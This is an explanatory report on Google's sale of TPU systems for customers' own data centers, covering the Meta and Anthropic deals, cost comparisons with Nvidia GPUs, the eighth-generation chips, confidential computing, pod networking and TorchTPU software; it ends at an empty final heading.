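# TPU@Premises: Google's sale of TPUs for customers' own data centers

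## What Google offered in 2025 and what it has delivered since

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google made the first TPUs more than a decade ago for its own needs, including voice recognition and language translation. For years Google kept the chips in its own data centers, where it used them for its own services and rented time on them to outside customers through its cloud business, Google Cloud. In 2026 Google also began selling TPUs to companies that install them in their own buildings, which brings it into direct competition with Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. The program became known as TPU@Premises through press coverage in November 2025.

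### The chip and the ways to get it

Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. An accelerator is any chip built to speed up this kind of computation. The most common accelerator is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which Nvidia and AMD sell. GPUs began as chips for drawing images on a screen. They are still fairly general, with thousands of small processors that run in parallel, and programmers can use them for many tasks, from video games to weather simulation.

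A TPU is more specialized than a GPU. Its core is a grid of units that multiply and add, and each unit passes numbers to its neighbor, so the chip fetches them from memory less often. That saves time and energy on AI work. But a TPU is of little use for most other work, and code written for GPUs may need changes before it runs well on one.

Ironwood is the seventh generation of TPU. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of fast memory, two modules for matrix multiplication and four for embeddings (the lists of numbers in which a model stores information), according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia shares drop on report Meta may buy AI chips from Google* (2025). Google connects up to 9,216 chips into a pod, a liquid-cooled group that works as one machine. A full pod has about 1.77 petabytes of fast memory.

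Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs are merchant accelerators, meaning that their designers sell them to outside buyers. The TPU became one only in 2026. Before then, customers had to rent TPUs in Google's data centers. A renter sends its data and models to Google, which provides the building, electricity, cooling and repairs, and is left with the chips when the contract ends. An owner has to arrange its own power and cooling, and takes the loss if a much better chip comes out a year later. But the owner also controls who can get near the hardware and can keep sensitive data in the building, which matters to banks and trading firms with strict security and compliance rules.

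Customers can now get TPUs in a third way, through other companies. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said on the October 28, 2026 earnings call of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that customers can still rent TPUs in Google's cloud, that they can buy TPU systems for their own data centers, and that Google is "broadening availability to other providers". Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, also reports that by a system Kurian meant the hardware together with its optical networking, its system software and its compilers, the programs that turn a model's code into instructions for the chip. Google is therefore selling assembled machines rather than chips alone.

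### The report of November 24, 2025

The Information, a subscription technology news site, first reported the plan on November 24, 2025. It cited unnamed people involved in the talks, who said Google had begun pitching some of its cloud customers on using TPUs in their own data centers. The report named Meta as one of those customers and also mentioned unnamed "big financial institutions."

The terms for Meta came from one person familiar with the discussions. According to a summary of the report published the same week by The Decoder, an AI news site, this person said Meta was considering spending billions of dollars on TPUs that would start running in Meta's facilities in 2027. SiliconANGLE added, from the same report, that Meta might first rent TPUs in Google's data centers during 2026. Nobody described an order, and it was unclear what Meta would buy, because it designs its own servers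 and racks for its data centers. SiliconANGLE thought Meta might take complete clusters like those Google runs, or buy only the chips and mount them in its own machines. It also could not tell which generation of TPU was under discussion, though a 2027 start pointed to Ironwood's successor.

The best-known figure in the report has weaker support than the rest. Google Cloud executives had said that the effort could help the company reach 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue, according to a person with knowledge of internal comments. This is an anonymous, secondhand account of an aspiration. By February 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) described the goal as up to 10% of Nvidia's data center revenue, rather than its total annual revenue, within the next few years.

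The Decoder also mentioned new software that would make TPUs easier to use, without naming it. This was probably TorchTPU or something closely related. TorchTPU lets developers run models written in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI models, on TPUs. PyTorch came out of Meta, and Google had been working on TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team since mid-2025, before the report about hardware came out (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*). In December 2025, a Google Cloud spokesperson still declined to give details of TorchTPU, DIGITIMES reported. Google described the software publicly in *TorchTPU* on April 7, 2026, and by October it was an open-source project in production use.

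The name TPU@Premises comes from reports and may well have been an internal or sales name. Google's executives have used plainer terms. They spoke of "TPU hardware" in April 2026 and "TPU systems" in October, and in November Vahdat wrote of customers who deploy TPUs in their own data centers. Anyone who searches Google's announcements for "TPU@Premises" is therefore likely to miss the sales.

Nvidia's shares closed 2.6% lower on November 25 as investors reacted to the report. Google's closed 1.6% higher, and those of Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design TPUs, gained 1.9%. Nvidia issued a public statement the same day.

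### From talks to deliveries

The first deal to follow was a rental. On February 26, 2026, The Information reported, again citing anonymous sources, that Meta had agreed to a multibillion-dollar contract to use TPUs in Google's cloud to train and run its next large language models. This matched the first half of the plan described in November. For the second half, Meta was talking to Google about buying millions of TPUs for its own data centers, but the two had not reached an agreement, according to SiliconANGLE.

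Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already made a larger commitment of the same kind. Google valued that deal at "tens of billions of dollars", and it gives Anthropic access to one million TPUs, enough to fill about 108 Ironwood pods. But Anthropic gets that access through Google's cloud, so the deal is a measure of demand for TPUs but not of demand for owning them.

On April 29, 2026, Google confirmed that it would sell TPU hardware. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors that the company would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers" in their own data centers. He linked the move to growing demand from AI labs, capital markets firms and high-performance computing, according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Just before, he had named three TPU customers: Thinking Machines Lab, an AI lab; Hudson River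 Trading, a trading firm; and Boston Dynamics, which makes robots. He did not say that any of them were buying the hardware, and all three may only rent TPUs.

Google Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts not yet counted as revenue, nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion at the end of March. On the same call, Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, attributed the rise to demand for AI products and to the inclusion of TPU hardware sales. Some customers had therefore signed for hardware by the end of March, about four months after the first report and before Google had told the public that it was selling any. Ashkenazi did not specify how much of the backlog was hardware, saying only that ordinary cloud contracts made up the majority.

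Ashkenazi also said Google expected to record a small percentage of the revenue from these agreements later in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. The amounts would vary by quarter, depending on when Google ships the machines.

Google delivered TPUs "to customer data centers for the first time in Q2," Ashkenazi said on July 22. By then it had begun to record a small amount of revenue from TPU orders. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* notes that this was the first time Google had included sales of TPUs to third parties in its cloud revenue, which came to $24.77 billion for the quarter. The sales were evidently still minor for the company. Pichai's edited remarks, which Google published on July 22 as *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), covered TPUs, networking and software but did not mention hardware sales.

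The customers who received the machines are not publicly known. Ashkenazi did not name them or describe the commercial arrangements, and Ghoshal (2026) wrote in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that they could be large enterprises, governments or other cloud providers. Ghoshal also reported that Google still keeps most of its TPUs for its own models or to rent out. Pichai said on the July call that the company's first priority was having enough chips for its own frontier AI work, and that sales would grow within that limit.

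The tone had changed three months later, on October 28, when Kurian joined Alphabet's earnings call, which he does not usually do. He spent most of his time on TPUs and called system sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Google Cloud's revenue for the quarter was $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, its fastest growth on record. In the remarks that Haranas reports, Kurian gave no figure for system sales, but he said that Google Cloud Platform, the business that rents out computing, brought in the vast majority of revenue, and that growth without the system sales was still very strong. A contribution of anywhere from several hundred million dollars to a few billion would fit that description.

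Kurian's statement seems slightly at odds with Ashkenazi's April guidance that only a small percentage of the hardware revenue would come in 2026. Both can be true if the contracts are so large that a small part of their revenue can noticeably affect one quarter's results. Deliveries may also have run ahead of plan.

### How many customers have bought systems

Kurian said on the October 2026 call that Google Cloud had over 100 significant TPU customers. On November 9 Vahdat said it had "nearly 100", including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Neither figure is a count of TPU buyers, and the two probably differ because Kurian and Vahdat defined "customer" differently.

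Both figures cover everyone who uses TPUs, and most of these customers appear to rent them. Kurian said that customers start on Google Cloud Platform, and he asked investors to imagine the 100 or so growing in number and "scaling their use into TPU systems", which would make little sense if most of them already owned systems. The group that has bought hardware is smaller. Google has not disclosed its size or members, and the best description available is still "select group", from April.

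### Oracle, Crux AI and the Blackstone company

The route through other providers is the newest of the three. Oracle, whose cloud business competes with Google's, is due to offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027. Hale (2026), in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*, called it the first time that Google's TPUs would come to a rival cloud. Customers will still rent the chips, but from Oracle instead of Google. The change is bigger for Google, because a competitor will be using its chips to win business that Google Cloud might have had.

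Google has also made an agreement with Crux AI to offer TPU systems to customers. Haranas describes Crux AI as an AI infrastructure provider and cites it, along with Oracle, as an example of the wider distribution. CRN, the trade publication Haranas writes for, reported in 2026 on a new TPU company involving Google and the investment firm Blackstone.

Crux AI may be that company, since both are new outlets for TPUs outside Google's own cloud and both became news in the same year. But Haranas links to the Blackstone story in the same article without connecting the two, and the resemblance is not enough to treat them as one. Until Google, Blackstone or Crux AI says more, the safe count of named providers is two, Oracle and Crux AI. The Blackstone company is either a third provider or Crux AI itself.

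### Whether Meta has TPUs in its own buildings

Meta was the most prominent name in the November 2025 report. On October 22, 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Google's developer blog, that TPUs now serve AI in production at Meta through a new version of SGLang, a program that runs finished models and returns their answers to users. The new version works directly with PyTorch, while the older one relied on JAX, Google's own framework. The article's headline, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, makes a broader claim than its opening supports, and the opening does not establish whether Meta's purchase went ahead.

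"In production at Meta" doesn't establish where the chips are. Meta could be serving its users from TPUs it rents in someone else's data center, and it had reportedly signed a contract to rent them eight months earlier. HardverFokusz.hu's *A Meta a Google AI-chipjeit használja a PyTorch-hoz* (2026) also reports that Meta uses TPUs in production, without giving a location. Two days before the Tom's Hardware article, Simpson wrote for the TorchTPU team that "some of the largest Google Cloud customers" were using the software in production. If Meta is one of them, that wording suggests rental, though a cloud customer can also own hardware.

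The original report said TPUs would go into Meta's facilities from 2027, and in February 2026 the two companies had not yet agreed on a purchase. Meta could have signed after that and could even be among the unnamed customers who took delivery in the spring, but that would have been well ahead of the reported schedule. The evidence supports calling Meta a large renter of TPUs that has discussed buying them. Only the headline puts the chips in Meta's own data centers, and the text beneath it does not support that.

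## Why Google sells and why customers buy

Google began selling TPUs when it did not have enough of them. Pichai told investors on a call in April 2026 that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. Google cannot rent out a chip it has sold or use it for its own models. On the same call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked how Google thought about pricing the hardware, given the high return it already earned by renting TPUs on multiyear cloud contracts.

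### Google's reasons

Pichai pointed first to customers who want the machines on site. According to Alphabet's transcript, he said that capital markets firms with demanding AI workloads "wanted TPUs in their data centers", and that he saw the same demand in other industries and at some frontier AI labs. If such a firm won't move its work to Google's cloud and Google refuses to sell it hardware, the firm will probably buy from Nvidia. Haranas reports that Kurian made a similar argument in October, saying that systems in customers' and third parties' buildings broaden the market Google can address.

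Pichai also argued that outside sales help Google get "more economies of scale" and invest in the next generation, though he gave no figures. Designing a generation of chips, with its compilers and networks, costs roughly the same whether Google makes one million chips or five million. Outside sales spread that cost over more chips, and larger orders may also get Google better terms from its suppliers. Pichai described the company as "opportunistic" about selling and said it looks at the return on the capital it invests, so he was not presenting the sales as a way to gain market share at a loss.

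Electricity may be another reason Google sells TPUs, although Pichai did not mention it. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, identified power as the main limit on how fast Google could install TPUs. According to the analysis, Google often took up to three years to go from first talks to a signed contract with a new data center company. A customer who buys a TPU system supplies the building and the power, so Google can earn money from chips it would otherwise have to wait to install.

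### What the buyers want

Most of what is known about the buyers' motives comes from Google or analysts. For trading firms, Google's best example is Citadel Securities, a large market maker. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, reports that Ironwood runs the firm's research workloads two to four times faster at 30% lower cost. Some jobs that took days or weeks now take hours or minutes. Google does not name the machines it used for the comparison. The firm's research environment is in the cloud, so the example explains why a trading firm would want TPUs but not why it would want to own them.

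Besides control of sensitive data, trading firms probably want to own TPUs for speed. They keep their systems close to the exchanges, and a round trip to a distant cloud region adds delay. This is an inference from how such firms work. Pichai said only that they had asked for TPUs on site.

AI labs simply need more computing power than any one supplier can provide. Anthropic is the clearest case. Google announced that Anthropic would get access to its million TPUs through Google's cloud, but Patel and colleagues say Anthropic rents only 600,000 of them from Google and buys the other 400,000 outright, as finished racks worth about $10 billion. In their account, Broadcom sells Anthropic the racks, the cloud company Fluidstack installs and maintains them, and two former cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, supply the sites. If they are right, Anthropic is a major owner of TPUs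 as well as a renter, and it agreed to buy them months before Google confirmed any hardware sales.

Patel and colleagues say Anthropic bought the TPUs because it wanted to depend less on Nvidia and because the machines were inexpensive. They add that Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers who can tune its code for TPUs by hand. Few banks or retailers could do the same, so Anthropic's satisfaction with TPUs is weak evidence of how well they would serve an ordinary company.

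A lab can also benefit from TPUs without installing any. Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia GPUs before it deployed any TPUs. They argue that Nvidia protects its position at the leading labs by investing in them rather than openly cutting prices, which would lower its profit margins and frighten its shareholders. A lab that spends such an investment on GPUs in effect pays less for them. The estimate probably overstates the effect of TPUs, because Nvidia gets shares in return for its money and might have invested in OpenAI even if Google had not offered TPUs to other companies.

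Bargaining power is also Meta's most likely motive. Meta needs very large numbers of accelerators, and a second supplier would protect it from shortages and help it negotiate prices with Nvidia. Its engineering work with Google on TorchTPU makes a threat to switch more believable. Meta signed a rental contract first and kept talking about a purchase, which fits this motive but would also fit a need for more chips than Nvidia could deliver.

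### The evidence on cost

Cost is the reason all these buyers share, and it is usually measured as total cost of ownership. This is the price of the machine, spread over its working life, plus the cost of power, cooling, space and upkeep, expressed per chip per hour.

Patel and colleagues published the best-known comparison in November 2025. They estimated that an Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, then one of the newest GPU systems. Ironwood's peak computing speed and memory bandwidth were about 10% lower, so Google would get around 1.6 times as much peak performance per dollar. The cost difference came mainly from profit margins. Google pays Broadcom a substantial margin on TPUs, but Nvidia earns a larger one, both on the GPU and on the processors, switches and cables around it.

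Outside customers also pay Google's margin. Patel and colleagues estimate that these customers save up to 30% compared with the GB200 and about 41% compared with the later GB300. These figures are for renting TPUs from Google, although they are often quoted in discussions of TPU sales, and Patel and colleagues thought they reflected Anthropic's cloud price. The estimates come from a model of prices and parts, without any test of the chips at work.

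SemiAnalysis followed in September 2026 with a test of Ironwood on InferenceX, its benchmark for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) presents the first third-party results for Ironwood on that benchmark. SemiAnalysis ran Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 397 billion parameters, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs, using the same 8-bit number format on each. It then divided the measured speed by a modeled hourly cost for a large buyer.

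When each user received 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second, a million tokens cost about $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. The gap was widest at 20 tokens per second, where Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. But users waited longer for an answer to begin on Ironwood, 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

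Very little of that advantage came from speed, since Ironwood handled only about 5% more tokens per chip than either GPU at the same setting. The published ratios imply that SemiAnalysis's model put hourly costs at roughly $1.21 for an Ironwood chip, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. A buyer who negotiated a better price from Nvidia, or paid Google more than SemiAnalysis assumed, would see a smaller advantage or none.

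Nvidia was ahead in other parts of the test. Its GPUs can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but loses some quality, and Ironwood has no hardware for that format. Nvidia also did better when a GB300 rack of 72 linked GPUs processed prompts and generated answers on separate groups of chips. At mid-range response times, that setup delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, even with the TPUs priced at Google's own lower cost. Ibarra and colleagues expected the gap to close once Google's software for outside customers could divide the work the same way. Google's engineers had helped tune that software for the model in the test, so a customer with a different model might get worse results at first.

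*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times as much performance per dollar as its predecessor, Ironwood, in large-scale training, and that TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more than Ironwood in inference. *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat) describes the 80% gain as enough to serve nearly twice as many customers at the same cost. These figures from Google give TPU customers a reason to upgrade, but on their own they do not show that a TPU is cheaper than a current Nvidia GPU.

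Kurian's claim about payback may not apply to customers who buy TPUs. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, he said that Google earns back the cost of its AI servers in less than two years overall, and that its own chips take half as long as GPUs (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). He was talking about servers that Google owns and rents out, mostly on five-year contracts. Google gets TPUs without paying its own markup but buys GPUs at Nvidia's price, so its TPUs should pay back faster even if the two chips do equal work. A bank that buys a TPU system pays Google's markup and may have no rental income.

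The independent evidence supports a narrower claim than Google's marketing makes. In 2026, Ironwood was probably cheaper than Nvidia's B200 or B300 for a large buyer with good engineers running a well-tuned model at moderate speed. Neither SemiAnalysis study measured the cost of training a model on Google's and Nvidia's machines, or the cost of a small installation in an ordinary company's building.

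### The eighth generation

Google now has four systems in its eighth generation of TPUs. It announced TPU 8t and TPU 8i in April 2026 and added TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max on November 9. The two newer systems use the same chips as the first two, arranged differently. The table draws on *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* from Tom's Hardware and *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* from TechRadar. The host is the ordinary processor that prepares data and sends work to the TPUs.

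| System | Main use | Host processor | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Training large models | Google Axion (Arm) | 216 GB |
| TPU 8i | Inference with short delays | Google Axion (Arm) | 288 GB |
| TPU 8tx | Inference on confidential data, small-scale training | AMD EPYC (x86) | 216 GB |
| TPU 8i Max | Inference with very long inputs | Not stated | Not stated |

Google Cloud lists all four as "coming soon", while Ironwood is generally available. So the TPUs Google delivered to customers' buildings in the spring were probably Ironwood.

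TPU 8t and 8i can both calculate with 4-bit numbers, which removes one of Ironwood's weaknesses. Google also seems to have designed the 8t to keep costs down. It has 12.5% more memory than Ironwood but 11.5% less memory bandwidth, and the slower memory lowers the cost per chip, according to an analysis by the computing news site The Next Platform, cited by Tom's Hardware.

TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for customers whose models work through very long inputs. Dotson (2026) explains in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that a model's context window is the amount of material it can consider at once. The largest common size, one million tokens, is about 750,000 words. A chip with too little memory has to keep moving that material in and out, which takes time and power. Google promises twice the computing power, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth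 of the 8i. Dotson reports that main memory capacity doubles too, which would make 576 GB, but Google's product page mentions only the main memory's bandwidth.

The package also fits twice as much silicon into the same rack space, which helps an owner who is short of floor space. But Tom's Hardware calculates that it would reach about 20 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) with 4-bit numbers, compared with 50 for Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin. The memory bandwidths are closer, at about 17 and 22 terabytes per second. Google has not announced a price for the 8i Max, so buyers cannot yet judge whether it is good value.

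TPU 8tx addresses the security concerns of banks, governments and other regulated buyers. It uses the 8t's chip but replaces Google's Axion host with an AMD EPYC processor. EPYC is an x86 processor, the type that most companies' server software already runs on. Axion uses the Arm design, so a company may have to rebuild or replace some of its programs to use it. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) lists x86 compatibility among AMD's contributions to the system. Google has not directly explained its choice, but security was probably the bigger reason. TechRadar notes that Google's existing confidential computing services run on x86 machines from AMD and Intel, and not on Axion.

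### What confidential computing protects on site

Companies routinely encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network. But a computer normally has to decrypt the data to process it, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read it. Confidential computing uses hardware to close much of this gap. In TPU 8tx, the AMD processor encrypts the contents of its memory and checks a TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. Prompts, intermediate results and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU. While the TPU works on them, they are protected by hardware isolation, which keeps other programs out, rather than by encryption.

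In Google's cloud, the main benefit is protection from the cloud operator. Gibson reports that Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, said customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure". That benefit mostly disappears when a bank runs the machine in its own building, because the bank is then the operator. Lohmeyer told reporters that select customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centers, where it would protect against people other than the operator.

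Some of those people work inside the building. A bank's system administrators, an outside repair technician or the staff of a rented data center may all have access to the machine but no right to see client data. Lohmeyer argued that the technology lowers the risk from people with physical access, including in third-party facilities. It should also limit what an intruder can read after taking over the host's operating system. It offers little protection against an employee who is allowed to query the model and misuses the answers, or against a flaw in the bank's own application.

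The other use is to protect a model from the owner of the machine. If an AI lab puts its best model on a bank's hardware, the bank, or someone who breaks into it, could copy the weights. With confidential computing, the lab can require proof of what hardware and software the machine is running, called attestation, before it releases the key that unlocks the model. The bank could then use a leading model without sending its data out, and the lab would not have to hand over a readable copy. Google sells both TPUs and the Gemini models, so this could let it sell to customers who refuse to use either in the cloud.

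This is also the hardest promise to keep, because a machine's owner has unlimited time alone with it and can open the case. TechRadar reports that key security details of the 8tx remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well it would resist a determined owner. Google is also catching up, since its cloud customers can already get confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs.

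## Nvidia's reply and the obstacles to running TPUs elsewhere

Nvidia responded to the report about Meta with a short statement on X on November 25, 2025, the day its shares fell and Alphabet's rose. In *Nvidia is so spooked by Google’s sudden AI comeback*, Roytburg (2025) described this as a rare step for a company that other firms usually have to respond to. The share price moves are weak evidence about TPU sales, because Alphabet's shares had already been climbing on good reviews of its Gemini 3 model.

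Tom's Hardware's *Google TPUs garner attention as AI chip alternative* (2025) quotes Nvidia's full statement. Nvidia congratulated Google, noted that it still supplies Google, and said it was "a generation ahead of the industry". It called its platform the only one that runs every AI model everywhere. It also claimed greater "performance, versatility, and fungibility" than ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which are chips designed for a narrow set of jobs, such as the TPU. Hardware is fungible if its owner can easily move it to other work or rent it to someone else.

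### How well Nvidia's claims hold up

Nvidia was ahead on speed in November 2025, but by less than the "generation" it claimed. xpu.pub's *Google TPU Draws Attention Amid Meta’s Interest* rated Ironwood's raw performance as similar to that of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and GB200, except that Ironwood can't use the lowest-precision number formats. Ironwood became generally available about a year after Blackwell, according to Patel and colleagues. They also argue that Nvidia's published peak speeds overstate what its chips can do, because the chips can't get enough power to sustain the clock speeds on which those peaks are based. Blackwell reached only 70-something percent of its peak even in tests designed to push it as hard as possible.

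When Ibarra and colleagues tested the chips in September 2026, Nvidia's GPUs were faster per chip at most settings, and Ironwood's advantage came mainly from its lower cost. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU is faster still. So the claim is fair about speed per chip, but it doesn't show which machine is the better buy.

Brian Kersmanc, a portfolio manager at GQG Partners, countered Nvidia's argument that AI runs on its platform by citing Gemini 3, which Google trained entirely on TPUs. This shows that a leading lab can do without Nvidia, but not that there are models Nvidia's GPUs can't run. Nvidia's claim to run every model matters more for openly available models, which a bank or retailer might download and run itself. Work on vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving such models, focuses on supporting new models on Nvidia's chips the day they are released. Ibarra and colleagues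 describe same-day coverage for AMD as passable, and TPUs did not yet have it in September 2026.

"Everywhere" was close to the truth when Nvidia wrote it. Its chips were in rival clouds, company data centers, desktop workstations and robots, while outside customers could use TPUs only through Google Cloud. Google's deliveries in 2026 and Oracle's plans for 2027 have narrowed that gap. But a company can try Nvidia's platform on one workstation, and it has no comparable way to start with a data center TPU. Google's small Edge TPU is a different design.

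The claim about fungibility is the strongest of the four, especially for a customer who owns the machine, since one who rents from Google can let the contract end. Tom's Hardware considered TPUs unsuitable for scientific simulations and general-purpose computing. That may be too sweeping, since Pichai mentioned high-performance computing as a source of demand for TPUs in April 2026. Still, a rack of GPUs that its owner no longer needs has many other uses and potential renters, while the owner of a TPU system has to find a buyer or renter whose engineers can use it.

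### How a pod links its chips

The main physical difference between a TPU data center and a GPU data center is how Google connects the chips. An Ironwood rack contains 64 chips on 16 trays of four. They are wired as a 4×4×4 cube, although they sit in ordinary trays. Each chip links directly to six neighbors, two along each dimension. Patel and colleagues explain that two of these links run through the tray's circuit board, while the rest use copper cables if they stay inside the cube.

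A chip on the outside of the cube has no neighbor on its outer side, so Google connects it by optical fiber to the chip at the opposite end of its row. This turns the row into a ring and halves the longest distance data has to travel along it. A three-dimensional grid whose rows are all rings is called a 3D torus.

The fibers pass through optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to steer light from an incoming fiber to an outgoing one. Each path stays in place until software changes it. An ordinary network switch instead converts the light to electrical signals and reads each data packet's destination to forward it. To combine two racks into one 128-chip machine, the software redirects the fibers on one side of each cube to the other cube instead of back to the same cube's opposite side.

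Each of a cube's six faces has 16 chips, so every cube needs 96 optical connections. A full pod of 144 cubes needs 13,824 connections. Each switch has 288 ports, so Google needs 48 switches. The racks in a job don't have to stand next to one another. If a chip or link fails, software can route around it in seconds without a technician moving any cables.

Nvidia's NVL72 rack instead connects 72 GPUs to electrical switches through a panel of built-in connectors, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. In a torus, data may have to pass through several chips to reach its destination. But Nvidia's fastest network connects only 72 GPUs in this design, and larger jobs have to use a slower network between racks. In late 2025, TPU customers could already run jobs on up to 2,048 chips within the torus.

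Few companies outside the AI labs need that many chips. In the SemiAnalysis test, engineers split a model with 397 billion parameters across eight devices. Each Ironwood chip counts as two devices, so one tray of four chips was apparently enough. A bank running a few models of that size would pay for the network but might never use its greatest strength.

### What a buyer has to change in the building

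The first obstacle is power. Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's million-TPU project at more than one gigawatt. That works out to over 1 kilowatt per chip, including its share of the other equipment, or at least 64 kilowatts per rack. Many company server rooms were built for around 10 kilowatts per rack, so they would need new electrical equipment and perhaps a larger grid connection. This is a rough estimate from the whole project's size, and a real rack could draw more or less.

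The building also needs liquid cooling for Ironwood, although Google has made air-cooled racks for some earlier TPU generations. Coolant flows through plates attached to Ironwood's chips, and valves adjust the flow to each chip's workload. The parts that regulate the chips' voltage are on the back of the board and need their own cold plate. A buyer therefore has to run pipes to every rack and carry the heat out of the building.

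A data center that already houses Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks has much of this in place, but it lacks the optical network. ITdaily's *Nvidia Responds Sharply to Rumors about Meta and Google TPUs* summarizes an argument from The Register that the optical switches would make a move to TPUs hard even for Meta. Google now sells the networking as part of the system, so a customer doesn't have to design it, but the customer still needs room for the switches, fiber between them and the racks, spare parts, and staff who can find faults in a kind of network they have probably never run. Meta also designs its own racks, so it would have to either make room for Google's or adapt its own.

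Patel and colleagues consider Google's TPU rack much simpler than Nvidia's, which packs its chips more densely and relies on a built-in connector panel. Google links its trays with external cables, which should be easier to reach and replace.

Anthropic's arrangement with Fluidstack gives an idea of the staff required. Fluidstack handles the setup and cabling, runs the new machines hard to expose early failures, tests them before acceptance, and provides technicians for later repairs. Anthropic employs former Google engineers and still hired another company for this work, so most banks would probably do the same.

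A buyer can't assume that the next system will fit the same network. TPU 8t keeps Ironwood's 3D torus, but TPU 8i uses a flatter design called Boardfly. In a group of about 1,000 chips, Boardfly cuts the longest route between chips from roughly 16 steps to 7, which reduces delays in responding to requests. A company that bought Ironwood and later added TPU 8i would have to maintain two kinds of network.

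### Why PyTorch models were hard to run on TPUs

The software obstacle affected customers who rented TPUs as well as those who owned them. Most developers write models in PyTorch, which normally carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it. This "eager" mode makes it easy to inspect results and find mistakes, but TPUs work best when a compiler sees a large part of the program in advance and plans the whole computation. Google built its own framework, JAX, around a compiler of this kind called XLA.

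In 2020 Google released PyTorch/XLA to connect the two. It collected operations until it had enough to compile together. Simpson acknowledges that developers had to change their code to mark the parts to compile, that compilation was very slow, and that there was no eager mode. According to Patel and colleagues, some of Meta's AI researchers used PyTorch/XLA heavily, but it didn't spread within the company, and Meta canceled its TPU contracts in 2023, two years before the talks of 2025.

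The serving programs then reached TPUs through JAX. vLLM used a translator called TorchAX, which turned PyTorch operations into JAX ones, and its developers promised that models would run without code changes. Patel and colleagues doubted this because vLLM supported so few models on TPUs. The SGLang developers built a separate engine instead. LMSYS's *SGLang-Jax* (2025) explains that they chose JAX because Google had designed it for TPUs from the start. LMSYS (2026) reported that by July 2026 the engine could run many well-known model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. But each new model or feature required separate work for that engine. Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, told PyTorch users in April that getting access to TPUs through their framework "has always been difficult", The Stack reported.

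### What TorchTPU lets developers run

TorchTPU lets PyTorch use a TPU as an ordinary device, without going through JAX. In the simplest case, a developer moves a model from a GPU to a TPU by changing "cuda", the name of Nvidia's programming platform, to "tpu" in the code. Eager mode works, and so do PyTorch's usual tools for compiling a model and dividing it among chips. XLA still compiles the model.

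Simpson's team checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, run this way. They include language, speech and image models. This is good evidence that ordinary PyTorch code now works on TPUs, but the team checked only whether the models ran, not how fast. Many of them are also small or several years old, such as BERT and ResNet, and are easier to support than the newest large models.

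TorchTPU also works for training. Google has verified it on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). In one test, training an 8-billion-parameter model used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical computing speed. Patel and colleagues give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's GPUs, but the two figures aren't fairly comparable because Google's is the best result for one fairly small model.

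Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that the new versions of SGLang and vLLM are built on TorchTPU and that most models need no conversion to JAX. According to HardverFokusz.hu, vLLM reached 700 tokens per second on Ironwood and beat Nvidia's GB200. The report doesn't give the model or the number of simultaneous users, both of which can greatly affect such a result.

### What still needs work

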